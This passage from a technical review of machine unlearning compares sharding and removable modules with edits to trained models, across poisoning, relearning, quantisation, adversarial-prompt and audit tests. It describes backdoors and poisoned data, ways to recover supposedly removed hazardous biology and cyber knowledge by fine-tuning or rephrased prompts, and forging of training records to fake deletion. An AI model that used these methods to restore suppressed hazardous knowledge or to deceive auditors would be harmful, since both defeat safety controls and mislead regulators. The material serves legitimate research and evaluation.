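- examples that make it misclassify one chosen target
- backdoors that a particular word in the prompt activates
- ordinary examples with random noise added

No method removed the effects of all four. Whether a method worked depended on the task and the kind of poison, whereas retraining without the poisoned examples would have worked every time.

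The random noise is the most sensitive of these tests, since it barely affects accuracy and still leaves a measurable trace. The tester adds a noise vector ξ to an image, with standard deviation ε for each pixel, and keeps a copy of ξ. After unlearning, the tester calculates

I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean image. The score I measures how closely this gradient lines up with the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy image shifts the mean upwards.

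If unlearning leaves a mean of 0.2, one image isn't enough to detect it. But the average over 500 poisoned images has a standard error of 0.045, so 0.2 is more than four standard errors above zero. The test needs a single training run and no shadow models. Its main limits are that the tester has to plant the noise before training and that natural examples may leave different traces.

In a real attack, the operator often finds only some of the poisoned data. The retrained reference is then a poor standard, because the remaining poison gives the new model the same fault. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that retraining failed even when the operator had identified 80 percent of the manipulated data, which made up 1 percent of the training set. Yet selective synaptic dampening removed one kind of backdoor when only 10 percent of the manipulated data had been identified. Schoepf and Foster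 (2024), in *Potion*, adapted dampening to partly identified poison and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 percent to 1.41 percent.

These successes are consistent with the failures that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, because a fixed trigger probably affects fewer parameters than poison spread over many unrelated images. *MUBox* also found in 2025 that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

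### Relearning and other changes to the weights

A relearning test shows whether the parameters still hold knowledge that no longer appears in the model's outputs. If the test trains the model on the forget set itself, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may be learning the material again.

In a 2024 paper, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by splitting unrelated facts into two groups. They trained the unlearned model on one group and tested it on the other. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so if the model then gets birthdays in the second group right, its weights must have still held them after unlearning. According to 凤凰网, accuracy recovered to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

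After unlearning, the test recovered nothing from a corrected dataset of random names and birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning, but it still recovered facts learned in pretraining. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* also describes a check in which the researchers trained such facts into one set of layers and applied gradient ascent only to other layers. This ensured that the facts were still present, and the test recovered them.

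When an unlearned model passes a retraining test, the result holds only for the data and training settings that the tester tried. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reversed unlearning by training on small amounts of data, even when that data was only loosely related to the forget set. A tester who tries only closely related data may therefore miss an easier way to reverse the unlearning.

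Storing each of an unlearned model's weights in four bits can restore a substantial part of the removed knowledge without any training. Companies often compress models this way to fit them on ordinary hardware. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* repeated the finding on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One likely reason for the recovery is rounding, since four bits allow only 16 different values. If the nearest permitted values are 0.5 and 0.6, an edit that moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 disappears, because both round to 0.5. A developer should therefore also test the compressed model before releasing it.

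The Anthropic researchers looked for suppressed knowledge more directly. Each of their models had about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to put some suppressed answers back in first place. They found two kinds of suppression:

- Some methods make cybersecurity text disturb the model's internal calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test were of this kind.
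- Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and a method called TAR block the answer late in the calculation, after earlier layers seem to have worked it out. They do this by raising the activity of neurons that respond to all text, typically by 3 to 50 times and under TAR by several hundred.

After unlearning with K-FADE or CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's internal signals in a common direction. With that direction removed, the model ranked the right answer first on 72 to 84 percent of questions, up from 32 to 47 percent. Restoring neurons requires access to the original model, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for attack.

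### Adversarial questioning

Most users of a language model can't change its weights, but they can rephrase their questions. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested how much rephrasing matters in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They posted the paper in August, and Microsoft Research presented it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) on 30 November.

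Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors in TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to the resulting model. AltPO is data-driven, since it trains on substitute answers. NPO, SimNPO and RMU edit the model. SPUL and ICUL leave the weights unchanged. SPUL adds a few trained vectors to the input, and ICUL adds worked examples to the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question the model is meant to forget.

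For the four methods that change the weights, the researchers then used a second language model to write eight kinds of adversarial prompts for each of 40 questions about two removed authors. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. The recovery rate is the share of answers that scored above 0.2.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors removed | Forget quality, 20 authors removed | Recovery rate, 2 authors removed |
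|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

SimNPO had nearly perfect forget quality and the best membership-inference score of the six methods, yet its recovery rate was only 12.8 points below that of the model with no unlearning. Forget quality has low statistical power with 40 questions, which may explain part of this discrepancy but can't explain all of it, because NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored above 0.9 with 400 questions.

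The gap between NPO and AltPO is 8 answers out of 320, too small to show whether editing or altered data works better. RMU did clearly worse than the other three. The rates also ranged from 45 to 95 percent depending on the kind of prompt. Questions that leaked badly under one method often did not leak under another (correlations between methods were at most 0.29), so a tester can't just reuse the questions that exposed one method to check the next.

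The recovery rates probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues give no rate for a model retrained without the two authors, which would still get some answers right by guessing. Their main example is the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which SimNPO's model correctly gave as Kuwait City. A model trained without data about him might well guess the same from his name.

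The automatic scorer also counted some wrong answers as leaks. When one researcher checked ten answers without seeing the scores, the researcher's judgments matched the scorer's on seven. Of the other three, the scorer counted invented facts as correct in two, including the wrong occupations for an author's parents, and missed a correct answer in one. Across all 1,280 answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap with the correct answers, but a fluent wrong answer can also share many words with the right one.

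Some of the recovered text is too specific to be a guess. After NPO, the model repeated word for word a long sentence about how the professions of another author's parents had shaped his writing. After AltPO, it named the French literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. The study shows that these methods left some knowledge behind, but it doesn't measure how much. It also covers only one small model and two invented people.

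Plain questions in seven other languages recovered much less, with only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95 percent) passing the word-overlap threshold. Without a rate for the original model, this may show only that a model fine-tuned on English facts answers poorly in other languages. The measure may also have missed correct answers in non-Latin scripts, since Arabic, Hindi and Japanese all scored zero. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) runs a more controlled version of this test with matched translations of the TOFU facts, where the operator unlearns in one language and the tester asks in another.

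A model that resists adversarial prompts offers users some protection, at least against the kinds of prompt tested. However, its weights may still hold the knowledge, which relearning could recover.

### Why matching parameters cannot prove deletion

Even a perfect match with a retrained model would not prove that an operator had deleted anything, because different data can produce the same training step. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

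In the one-parameter model from the first section, suppose a batch contains example A, with right answer 4, and example B, with right answer 2. The average gradient is w − 3. A batch with right answers 1 and 5 has the same average gradient, so it moves w to the same place. An operator asked to delete A could leave the model as it is, replace the first batch with the second in the training record, and claim that the model never saw A. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

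Real networks have far more parameters to match, but large batches make forging easier. If one example's gradient has variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so large batches from the same source have nearly identical average gradients. Thudi and colleagues prove that forging can reach any chosen accuracy if the operator can make the batches large enough. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, they drew random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose result was closest to that of the real step. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged step ended about 0.000001 away from the real one.

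Thudi and colleagues conclude that the same parameters can count as both unlearned and not unlearned, so inspecting a finished model cannot show whether unlearning took place. This is a strong argument against definitions based only on whether a model's parameters are close to those of some retrained model. It is weaker against (ε, δ)-unlearning, which compares how likely each outcome is, because the forger picks batches to imitate A, and ordinary random training on the retain set would almost never pick the same ones. Thudi and colleagues reply that an operator could also adjust how often each batch is drawn, so that the forged records have the right distribution too. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but an outsider still needs evidence that the operator ran the certified method.

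### Auditing the procedure instead

If the final parameters can't prove deletion, an auditor can check how the operator produced them. The operator records each batch and the parameters before and after it, and the auditor repeats some or all of the steps. Thudi and colleagues warn that an operator can also forge this record, because someone with the genuine record needs to change only the steps that used the deleted data.

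Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to catch than first feared. Repeating a training step never gives exactly the same numbers on different hardware, so an auditor has to allow for a small error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this ordinary error and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. They also describe a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues that allows no error, but it works only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

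Exact forgeries may exist in theory. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches can share a gradient, but most of them are not valid images, and they suspect that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of forging another unless someone has engineered the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the underlying data. It also includes defences against two known forging attacks.

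Isolating data in shards suits this kind of audit because a SISA operator has a record of which shard held each example, along with checkpoints from before and after the example entered training. The auditor can repeat the retraining of that shard's sub-model from the last checkpoint before the example, and the design guarantees that no other sub-model trained on it. The operator should commit to the shard assignments before any deletion request arrives, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Otherwise, it could later claim that the example had been in a different shard.

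Removable modules are only partly auditable. Anyone with the weights can confirm that the module is gone, and an auditor can use a training record to check which examples the operator allowed to update it. But the auditor still has to measure how much influence leaked into the remaining parameters, because the record doesn't contain that information.

Operators who edit a finished model often have no record of the original training, particularly if another company trained it, though some could keep one. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) deletes data by replaying a logged run, and its test on Llama 3.2 1B logged all 2,500 small batches of a fine-tuning run on TOFU. DeltaGrad and amnesiac unlearning also depend on stored training steps. For gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, an audit can confirm that the operator ran the edit as described. However, Wang and colleagues point out that an approximate method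 may not remove everything even when it is run faithfully, so the auditor would still need the behavioural tests to look for what remains.

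## Which family has left less behind in direct comparisons?

The 2024 survey by Li and colleagues lists the main advantages and drawbacks of each branch of approximate unlearning. Data isolation suits most types of model, they write, but does not unlearn completely. The gradient-based branch, which is model-driven, has the same listed drawback, so the ratings favour neither family on completeness. Among the other branches, data modification harms the model and uses storage, influence-based methods need complicated calculations, and Fisher-based and distillation-based methods take a lot of time.

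These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some fit the experiments poorly. The survey rates Fisher-based methods as maintaining the original model's performance, but Fisher noise made Golatkar and colleagues' small network misclassify 8 percent of the retained images. The rating for data isolation also covers only sharded methods, although most direct comparisons with editing use removable modules.

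### Benchmarks on image models

*MUBox* compares 23 methods from both families, including SISA, boundary unlearning, Fisher noise and SCRUB, on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. Its six test situations include forgetting the images that the original model had learned best and forgetting those it had learned worst, whereas earlier papers mostly removed random examples or whole classes. Even methods that had won unlearning competitions worked in some situations and failed in others. Each method used the settings from its original paper, so some failures may come from settings chosen for a different task. Still, the uneven results make any single ranking of the two families on image models hard to defend.

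*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) compares SISA with two parameter edits, but reports accuracy and time, not residual influence. On CIFAR-10, a SISA ensemble scored 94.6 percent and an ordinary network 95.3 percent. With carefully chosen settings, an influence-based edit kept accuracy at 94.0 percent and took 111 seconds, while retraining took 1,539 seconds. A Fisher-based edit failed, and no change of settings helped. After it had removed 5 percent of the data, the network gave every picture the same label, though such a network would still pass many tests of forgetting.

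Sharding can also make a model look as if it has forgotten more than it has. *IDSISA* (2026) removed the cat class from CIFAR-10 and measured the models' average confidence on the deleted pictures. A single network retrained without cats still averaged 0.681, because cats share visual features with other animals, while a SISA ensemble averaged 0.134. The ensemble's confidence is lower because it combines sub-models that disagree. If three sub-models each give a different class a probability of 0.9, their average for each of those classes is only about 0.31. A membership test that uses low confidence as evidence of forgetting would therefore rank SISA above full retraining. The fair comparison for SISA is another sharded ensemble that never trained on the deleted class.

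### Relearning tests on language models

Researchers who developed removable modules have also tested them against methods that edit a finished model. The table gives their main results. For removed topics, a lower compute ratio means stronger removal.

| Model | Methods | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | SGTM, RMU, data filtering | Biology tokens needed to regain an unfiltered model's loss on biology | SGTM 92 million; RMU 13 million; strict filter 92 million; weak filter 85 million |
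| 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories | GRAM, MaxEnt, data filtering | Compute ratio on removed topics, before and after further training on them | GRAM 0.77 → 0.86; MaxEnt 0.84 → 0.98; filtering 0.78 → 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | REX, RMU | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, before and after ordinary fine-tuning | REX 32.4% → 42.8%; RMU 44.1% → 78.3% |

In the first test, Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on equal amounts of biology and other text. The original training set held about 137 million biology tokens. The RMU model caught up after training on about a tenth of that amount, while the SGTM model needed about two thirds.

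Because the test itself teaches biology, the filtered models are needed to show how long the subject takes to learn with little or no earlier training on it. The RMU model needed only about a seventh as much training as the strictly filtered model, which suggests that most of the biology was still in its weights. SGTM's small lead over the weakly filtered model is less informative because SGTM also started out worse on general text, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model that matched SGTM on general text. The two relearned biology at the same pace in the later stages of the test, so by this measure SGTM removed biology about as thoroughly as weak filtering did.

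Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with MaxEnt, an edit that trains the finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. They then trained each model for 75 steps on 128 text samples from each removed topic. This training closed about 40 percent of the gap to an ordinary model for GRAM and the filtered models, and 89 percent for MaxEnt, with a margin of error that includes full recovery. Results were similar with 800 million parameters and real scientific text, where further training reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

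The amount of relearning data limits what these results prove. In the larger experiments, Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per removed domain, whatever the size of the model. That is roughly a fifth of the domain's training text for their smallest model and 0.2 percent for their largest. GRAM and filtering both resisted relearning better as models grew, but part of that trend may be because the test was weaker for larger models. Roland and colleagues expect much more relearning data to restore some of the removed ability, even in filtered models.

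### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

The REX test in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* gives clearer evidence of residual influence because the further training did not teach the missing subject. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed, so a large rise on WMDP-Bio points to knowledge that was still in the weights. After this fine-tuning, RMU's score on Qwen3.5 was within 5 points of the original model's 83.2 percent.

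How much better REX did depends on who does the fine-tuning. The developer can put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and delete them afterwards, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them. REX's scores without the experts are therefore a better guide to what that person could recover. The table gives WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning, and its third column shows whichever usable edit had the lowest accuracy.

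| Subject and model | Original model | Lowest edit | REX, experts absent | REX, experts put back, then deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 84.0% | 76.0% (NPO) | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 84.5% | 75.6% (SimNPO) | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 60.8% (RMU) | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 55.3% | 40.6% (RMU) | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 59.1% | 40.1% (PDU) | 35.9% | 29.8% |
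| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 51.1% | 35.5% (PDU) | 35.7% | 34.0% |

With the full procedure, REX had the lowest score in all six cases. Without the experts, its lead on two of the models shrank to between 5 and 13 points on biology and 4 to 5 points on cybersecurity, and its lead on the third, Gemma 4, disappeared. NPO and SimNPO had removed little biology knowledge from Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, so their scores had little room to rise.

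REX finishes with a light RMU edit, so Jin and colleagues applied the same edit to the original Qwen3.5 model to test how much the removable experts contribute. After fine-tuning, that model scored 78.8 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 63.0 percent for the REX model. Moving knowledge into experts and deleting them therefore made the removal more durable, though much of the knowledge still came back.

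All three comparisons favour isolation, but each comes from researchers testing their own method. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues each compared their method with only one edit. However, Roland and colleagues tuned that edit, MaxEnt, separately for each set of topics, and Jin and colleagues tuned nine edits, which makes unfair settings less likely. The tests also cover whole subjects or story topics. A request to delete one person's records involves far less text, and knowledge of it may be stored differently.

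### Why memorised text is hard to cut out

Ghosal and colleagues propose that edits leave so much behind because ordinary training stores memorised text in the same parts of the network as general ability. They trained an ordinary model, without masking, on the repeated children's stories they used to test MemSinks. In a second dataset, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories so that the model also had to memorise nonsense.

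They then switched off the neurons most responsible for the memorised text, which they identified using pruning or integrated gradients. Integrated gradients estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output. It removed the random strings very effectively and did little other damage, but it was less effective on the natural stories. Both methods did more harm to the model's predictions on new stories when the memorised text was natural.

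The training losses fit this explanation. The model's predictions on new stories improved as it memorised the repeated ones, whereas research on mislabelled images has found that memorisation happens in a separate phase. MemSinks, which gives repeated texts their own removable neurons during training, removed more memorisation for the same damage than either method of cutting neurons out afterwards. This is a direct comparison on individual texts, but Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could recover them from what remains.

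They also prove a version of the claim for a two-layer linear network. The proof assumes that the network has two independent groups of features, general ones that serve ordinary text and others that could store a memorised text without affecting anything else. Under some further assumptions, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) does not converge to the solution that keeps the memorised text in the second group. Gradient flow tends towards the smallest parameters that fit the data, and reusing general features allows smaller parameters.

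Suppose a model has two weights, a for a general feature and b for a private one, and its output on a memorised text is 2a + b, where the right output is 1. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 would store the memory in b alone. But the gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, so training from zero ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. Deleting b leaves the output at 0.8. Deleting a would lower it to 0.2, but would also change the output on every other text that uses the general feature. An operator who knew how much this text had added to each weight could subtract those amounts, but they can no longer be read from the weights after training on thousands of texts.

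The theorem describes where training stores a text in a linear network. It does not rule out a successful edit, and language models are not linear. Both methods in the experiment switched off whole neurons, which is cruder than RMU or NPO. The results support entanglement as one cause of residual influence, but they do not show how much of RMU's recovery it explains.

### Edits that know where to look

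If entanglement is the problem, an edit should work better on a model whose training kept the forget set in known weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested this by continuing the training of two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal records of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group's records could update only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights in most of the network, while ordinary text could update every weight.

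The forget set came from three of the groups and the retain set from the other three. It covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences, so the test is much closer to a privacy request than a test that removes all knowledge of biology. Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held each group's records, so they could check whether an edit changed the right ones.

Current editing methods were poor at targeting the weights that held the records, and attacks designed to recover the records succeeded, even though the edits looked successful when judged by the models' answers. Boglioni and colleagues then applied a simple gradient-based edit at the correct location. It removed the records more thoroughly than the leading methods and resisted the same attacks well.

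This result supports isolation, and it comes from researchers who were not promoting a removable module of their own. The main advantage seems to be knowing where the data is, since even a simple edit worked when given the location. But the models in *LACUNA* were designed to confine their records to a small share of the weights. Ordinary training may not store data so compactly, in which case a better search method would help much less.

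### Edits built to resist relearning

The edits in the relearning comparisons above had no special protection against further training. Researchers have since developed several that do:

- **ILU** adds an invariance penalty, meant to make the unlearning hold whatever data somebody later uses for fine-tuning.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** trains the model to keep its forget loss low even after the worst small change to its weights. It can be combined with NPO.
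- **Gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU)** tries to block the gradients through which the model would relearn.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GSU and compares it with the other two. GSU first trains a disposable copy of the model on forget-set text and records which neurons' inputs rise. It then returns to the original model and pushes those inputs far below zero, while also suppressing the forbidden answers and training on retain data. The neurons use the SiLU activation function, whose slope is close to zero for very negative inputs (about −0.0004 at −10, compared with 0.5 at 0), so very little gradient would pass through a fully sealed neuron.

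In practice, GSU only partly seals the selected neurons. On Qwen3.5-2B, it reduced their average slope by about 24 percent on forget-set text. In an earlier experiment on the same model, Li, Wang and colleagues completely blocked updates through the 10 percent of channels that had changed most in a trial run. This reduced later learning by only 24 percent, which suggests that learning can also occur through other parts of the model.

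They tested the methods on TOFU and WMDP. For TOFU, they started with a model that had not been trained on 20 of the invented authors, applied each method using some facts about those authors, and then trained the model on other facts about them. The TOFU scores in the table measure how much of the correct answers an attacker could extract while the model kept at least 90 percent of its general ability. For WMDP, they started with Zephyr-7B, which already had the hazardous knowledge, and measured accuracy after 125 steps of an attack that used different documents from those used in the defence. Lower scores are better on both tests.

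| Method | TOFU, Llama 1B | TOFU, Llama 8B | TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50.1 | 53.7 | 98.5 | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| NPO | 47.1 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| RMU | 49.6 | 86.6 | 98.3 | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| ILU | 30.5 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| NPO with SAM | 45.6 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| GSU | 27.9 | 86.2 | 98.4 | 34.1% | 30.2% |

GSU and ILU made a clear difference on the smallest Llama model. On Qwen3.5-9B, no method offered real protection. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the three hardened edits did worse than no edit. This may be because the attack damaged the unedited model's general ability sooner, which would exclude its later, higher scores. Protection was better when the defender had trained on the same facts the attacker used. In that case, the extraction score after five passes on Qwen3.5-9B was 45 with GSU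 and 48 with SAM, compared with 91 without an edit. By the end of the attack, however, scores with both methods had reached more than 95.

On WMDP, ILU and SAM ended with higher biology scores than plain RMU, and GSU beat RMU by less than a point. The attack was probably too mild to distinguish the methods, since it ran for only 150 updates of 16 examples each and RMU's biology score stayed below 35 percent. In Jin and colleagues' much longer test on three newer models, two of those treated with RMU recovered almost completely. Further training had also reversed most of K-FADE's edit to Zephyr-7B.

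The TOFU test also measures resistance to learning rather than residual influence. The starting model had never seen the 20 authors, so it was already the retrained reference and had nothing to forget. An edit that makes this model slower to learn about them moves it away from the reference. A developer who wants to keep hazardous knowledge out of a public model may welcome that, but it isn't evidence that a person's data is gone after a privacy request. The edits didn't seem to stop models from learning in general, since GSU models fine-tuned on harmless text ended with almost the same loss as unedited ones.

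Hardening can make a relearning test harder to interpret, because slow relearning may mean either that the knowledge is missing or that the edit obstructs training. TAR, for example, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but Anthropic researchers found that it is among the methods that block answers late in the calculation.

The comparisons of SGTM, GRAM and REX did not include hardened edits, and Li, Wang and colleagues did not test any isolation methods. A fair comparison would test both kinds of method on the same model and forget set, with a long relearning run. It would also include a model trained on filtered data, to show how fast the subject can be learned from scratch.

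## When is each family the better choice?

Many of the methods have to be chosen before training starts. To build removable modules, a developer must label the unwanted data in advance. Sharding must also be set up before training, but it needs no labels because the developer only records which shard each example went into. Sharding therefore suits deletion requests that nobody can predict, such as those from individual users. Once an ordinary model is trained, the developer can retrain it, train it further on altered data or edit its parameters. REX is a partial exception because it adds removable experts after training.

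Isolation also has drawbacks even if no one ever requests a deletion. Sharding lowers accuracy on hard tasks and multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, while removable modules slow training slightly. Most editing methods have no such drawbacks until the first request arrives.

### How many requests arrive

Suppose that isolating some data adds 6 percent to the computation of a training run, which is close to SGTM's measured slowdown, and that each later edit takes 0.1 percent of a run. Deleting a module takes almost no computation, so isolation and editing use the same total computation at 60 edits.

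| Edits | Cost of isolation | Cost of editing | Ability left after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 20 | 6% | 2% | 54% |
| 60 | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| 200 | 6% | 20% | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that each edit removes 3 percent of the model's remaining ability. Ren and colleagues use this figure as an illustration in *SoK* and add that real losses are often larger. On these assumptions, repeated editing would ruin the model long before isolation saved any computation. To keep 95 percent of the model's ability through 60 edits, each edit would have to remove less than 0.09 percent. The methods also differ in how much residual influence they leave.

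The operator can avoid the compounding by returning to the original model each time and removing everything requested so far in one edit. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of requests, the total passes 6 percent at the eleventh request. Ren and colleagues cite work in which a random 5 percent of the forget set worked about as well as all of it, which would greatly reduce the computation. But the operator would have to keep the original model and at least some of the data behind every past request, which is awkward if people asked for that data to be erased.

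Isolation saves this work only when requests match what the developer isolated. A virology module doesn't help when a patient asks for a medical record to be removed, and random deletions soon affect most shards (with ten shards, ten deletions affect 6.5 on average). *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) suggests collecting unrelated requests as they arrive and leaving the requested data out of the next scheduled retraining. Many providers already retrain regularly to keep their models current, and Liu proposes that policymakers set the deadlines for fulfilling requests.

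### When the original data is gone

Deleting a module or an expert needs no data. Most other methods need the forget set, the retain set or both, but an operator may have discarded a person's records before the request to unlearn them arrives.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, address this problem for image models. Their method, presented in October, requires preparation while the photographs still exist:

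1. The operator runs each person's photographs through the trained network, averages the resulting internal features and stores the average, called a prototype, in an external memory.
2. For each new picture, the system retrieves a blend of prototypes, weighted towards those most similar to the picture, and adds it to the network's own features before predicting.
3. To forget someone, the operator deletes that person's prototype. The operator then trains the model for one pass on the retain set and a single photograph of the person that was not in the training data. This training lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on that photograph when the memory is disconnected, and preserves right answers when it is connected.

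Fan and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 that predicted facial attributes or age groups, removing at most 50 people's data at once. The method was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time to build the memory.

The paper's own measurements conflict on how much the model forgot. After five people were removed from a model trained on family photographs, a membership attack scored 0.52, where 0.5 means guessing. Yet the model's precision on those people's pictures was 82.0 percent, compared with 86.2 before unlearning and 50.9 for a retrained model, so it had kept most of its advantage over the retrained model. On a set of celebrity faces, precision fell to 50.5 percent, close to the retrained model's 50.1, but the attack scored 0.40, which is further from guessing.

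The memory also creates a privacy problem, because an operator who discards the training photographs for privacy would still hold a summary of every person in them. Fan and colleagues treat these prototypes as sensitive because they derive from people's photographs, but did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct anything from them.

### Who has the weights, and who needs proof

Liu distinguishes two reasons for unlearning. In access revocation, a person or company takes back data and may want proof that it is gone. In model correction, the developer wants a safer or more accurate model and can often settle for good test results.

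Exact sharding suits access revocation because an auditor can check the training procedure. Differential privacy can also provide mathematical guarantees, mostly for simple models. According to Liu, these guarantees weaken at best with the square root of the number of requests, so a hundred requests would weaken them at least about tenfold. Liu also considers them more practical for fine-tuning data than for the much larger pretraining set. Ren and colleagues point out that no theory currently guarantees that editing a large language model removes the targeted data's influence.

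Some researchers suggest that legal compliance may require real removal, while suppressing a model's outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. Suppression seems to be enough only when the developer keeps the weights private and can monitor how people use the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and ordinary fine-tuning brought back nearly all the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed in Qwen3.5. Hazardous knowledge therefore needs more durable removal from a model with public weights than from one available only through the company's own interface.

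### What data-protection authorities have said

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In February 2026, it described the right to erasure as one of the GDPR rights people exercise most often, and one they often complain about.

Its more recent guidance on AI puts much of the emphasis on keeping personal data out of training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation dated 7 July, ask developers to:

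- exclude unnecessary kinds of data, and websites that oppose scraping, before collection
- filter out items with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers
- delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible
- limit the risk that a model memorises and repeats what remains

The draft also covers developers who have no need to identify the people in their data. They do not have to collect extra information just to answer a request under Articles 15 to 20, which include the right to erasure, unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. This affects unlearning because an operator must find the forget set before removing it.

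Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary on the draft, argues that the EDPB has in effect accepted that nobody can yet really delete personal data from a trained model. It objects that output filters leave the data in the weights, so they should not count as reducing the intrusion on people's rights. It also questions the comparison with search engines, which the EU's top court allowed some flexibility over sensitive data. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, but a trained model has no comparable mechanism. Data isolation comes closest, but it usually works on a whole source or dataset rather than one person's data.

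Odia Kagan, of the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists remedies that authorities can impose, ranging from a fine to erasing certain people's data, the whole training set or the model itself. Before ordering a model erased, an authority has to consider whether that would be proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) also concerns prevention. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but committed not to after talks with the regulator. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and reminds people that they can opt out of AI training. The statement does not cover removing data from models already trained on it.

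### One person's records in a deployed model

When someone objects to the use of their data in a large language model already in use, an edit is the better choice, but only until the next full training run, which should leave that data out. The developer could not have known who would object, so no separate module holds that person's records. Under the figures assumed above, retraining for one person would take a thousand times as much computation as an edit. Training on substitute answers is a reasonable alternative. In the adversarial tests on invented authors, it left about as much information behind as NPO did.

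After an edit, however, the operator can't show that the records are gone. In the *LACUNA* experiments, the closest test to this case, current edits mostly missed the weights holding personal records. An edit can also overshoot and reveal whose data the operator removed. For a regulator who requires actual erasure, an edit may be no better than an output filter.

Finding the records is also difficult. Liu notes that a fact can appear in the training data in many forms. In June 2025, Ren and colleagues could find no commercial product that offered unlearning, so nobody had settled what a user should submit. But if the records were only in the fine-tuning data, an operator who had sharded that data among adapters, as in S3T, could remove a record exactly.

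### A licensed corpus that may be withdrawn

Isolation is clearly preferable here because the contract identifies the data before training, the owner would withdraw all of it at once, and both sides benefit from a deletion that an outsider can check. A separate expert, as in FlexOlmo without the optional router tuning, gives the strongest separation.

Whether isolation is worth the extra training depends on how likely the data is to be withdrawn. If isolation adds 6 percent to a training run and a withdrawal would otherwise require one full retraining, isolation requires less training on average whenever the chance of withdrawal exceeds 6 percent. Data whose licence ends around the time of a planned retraining may not need isolation.

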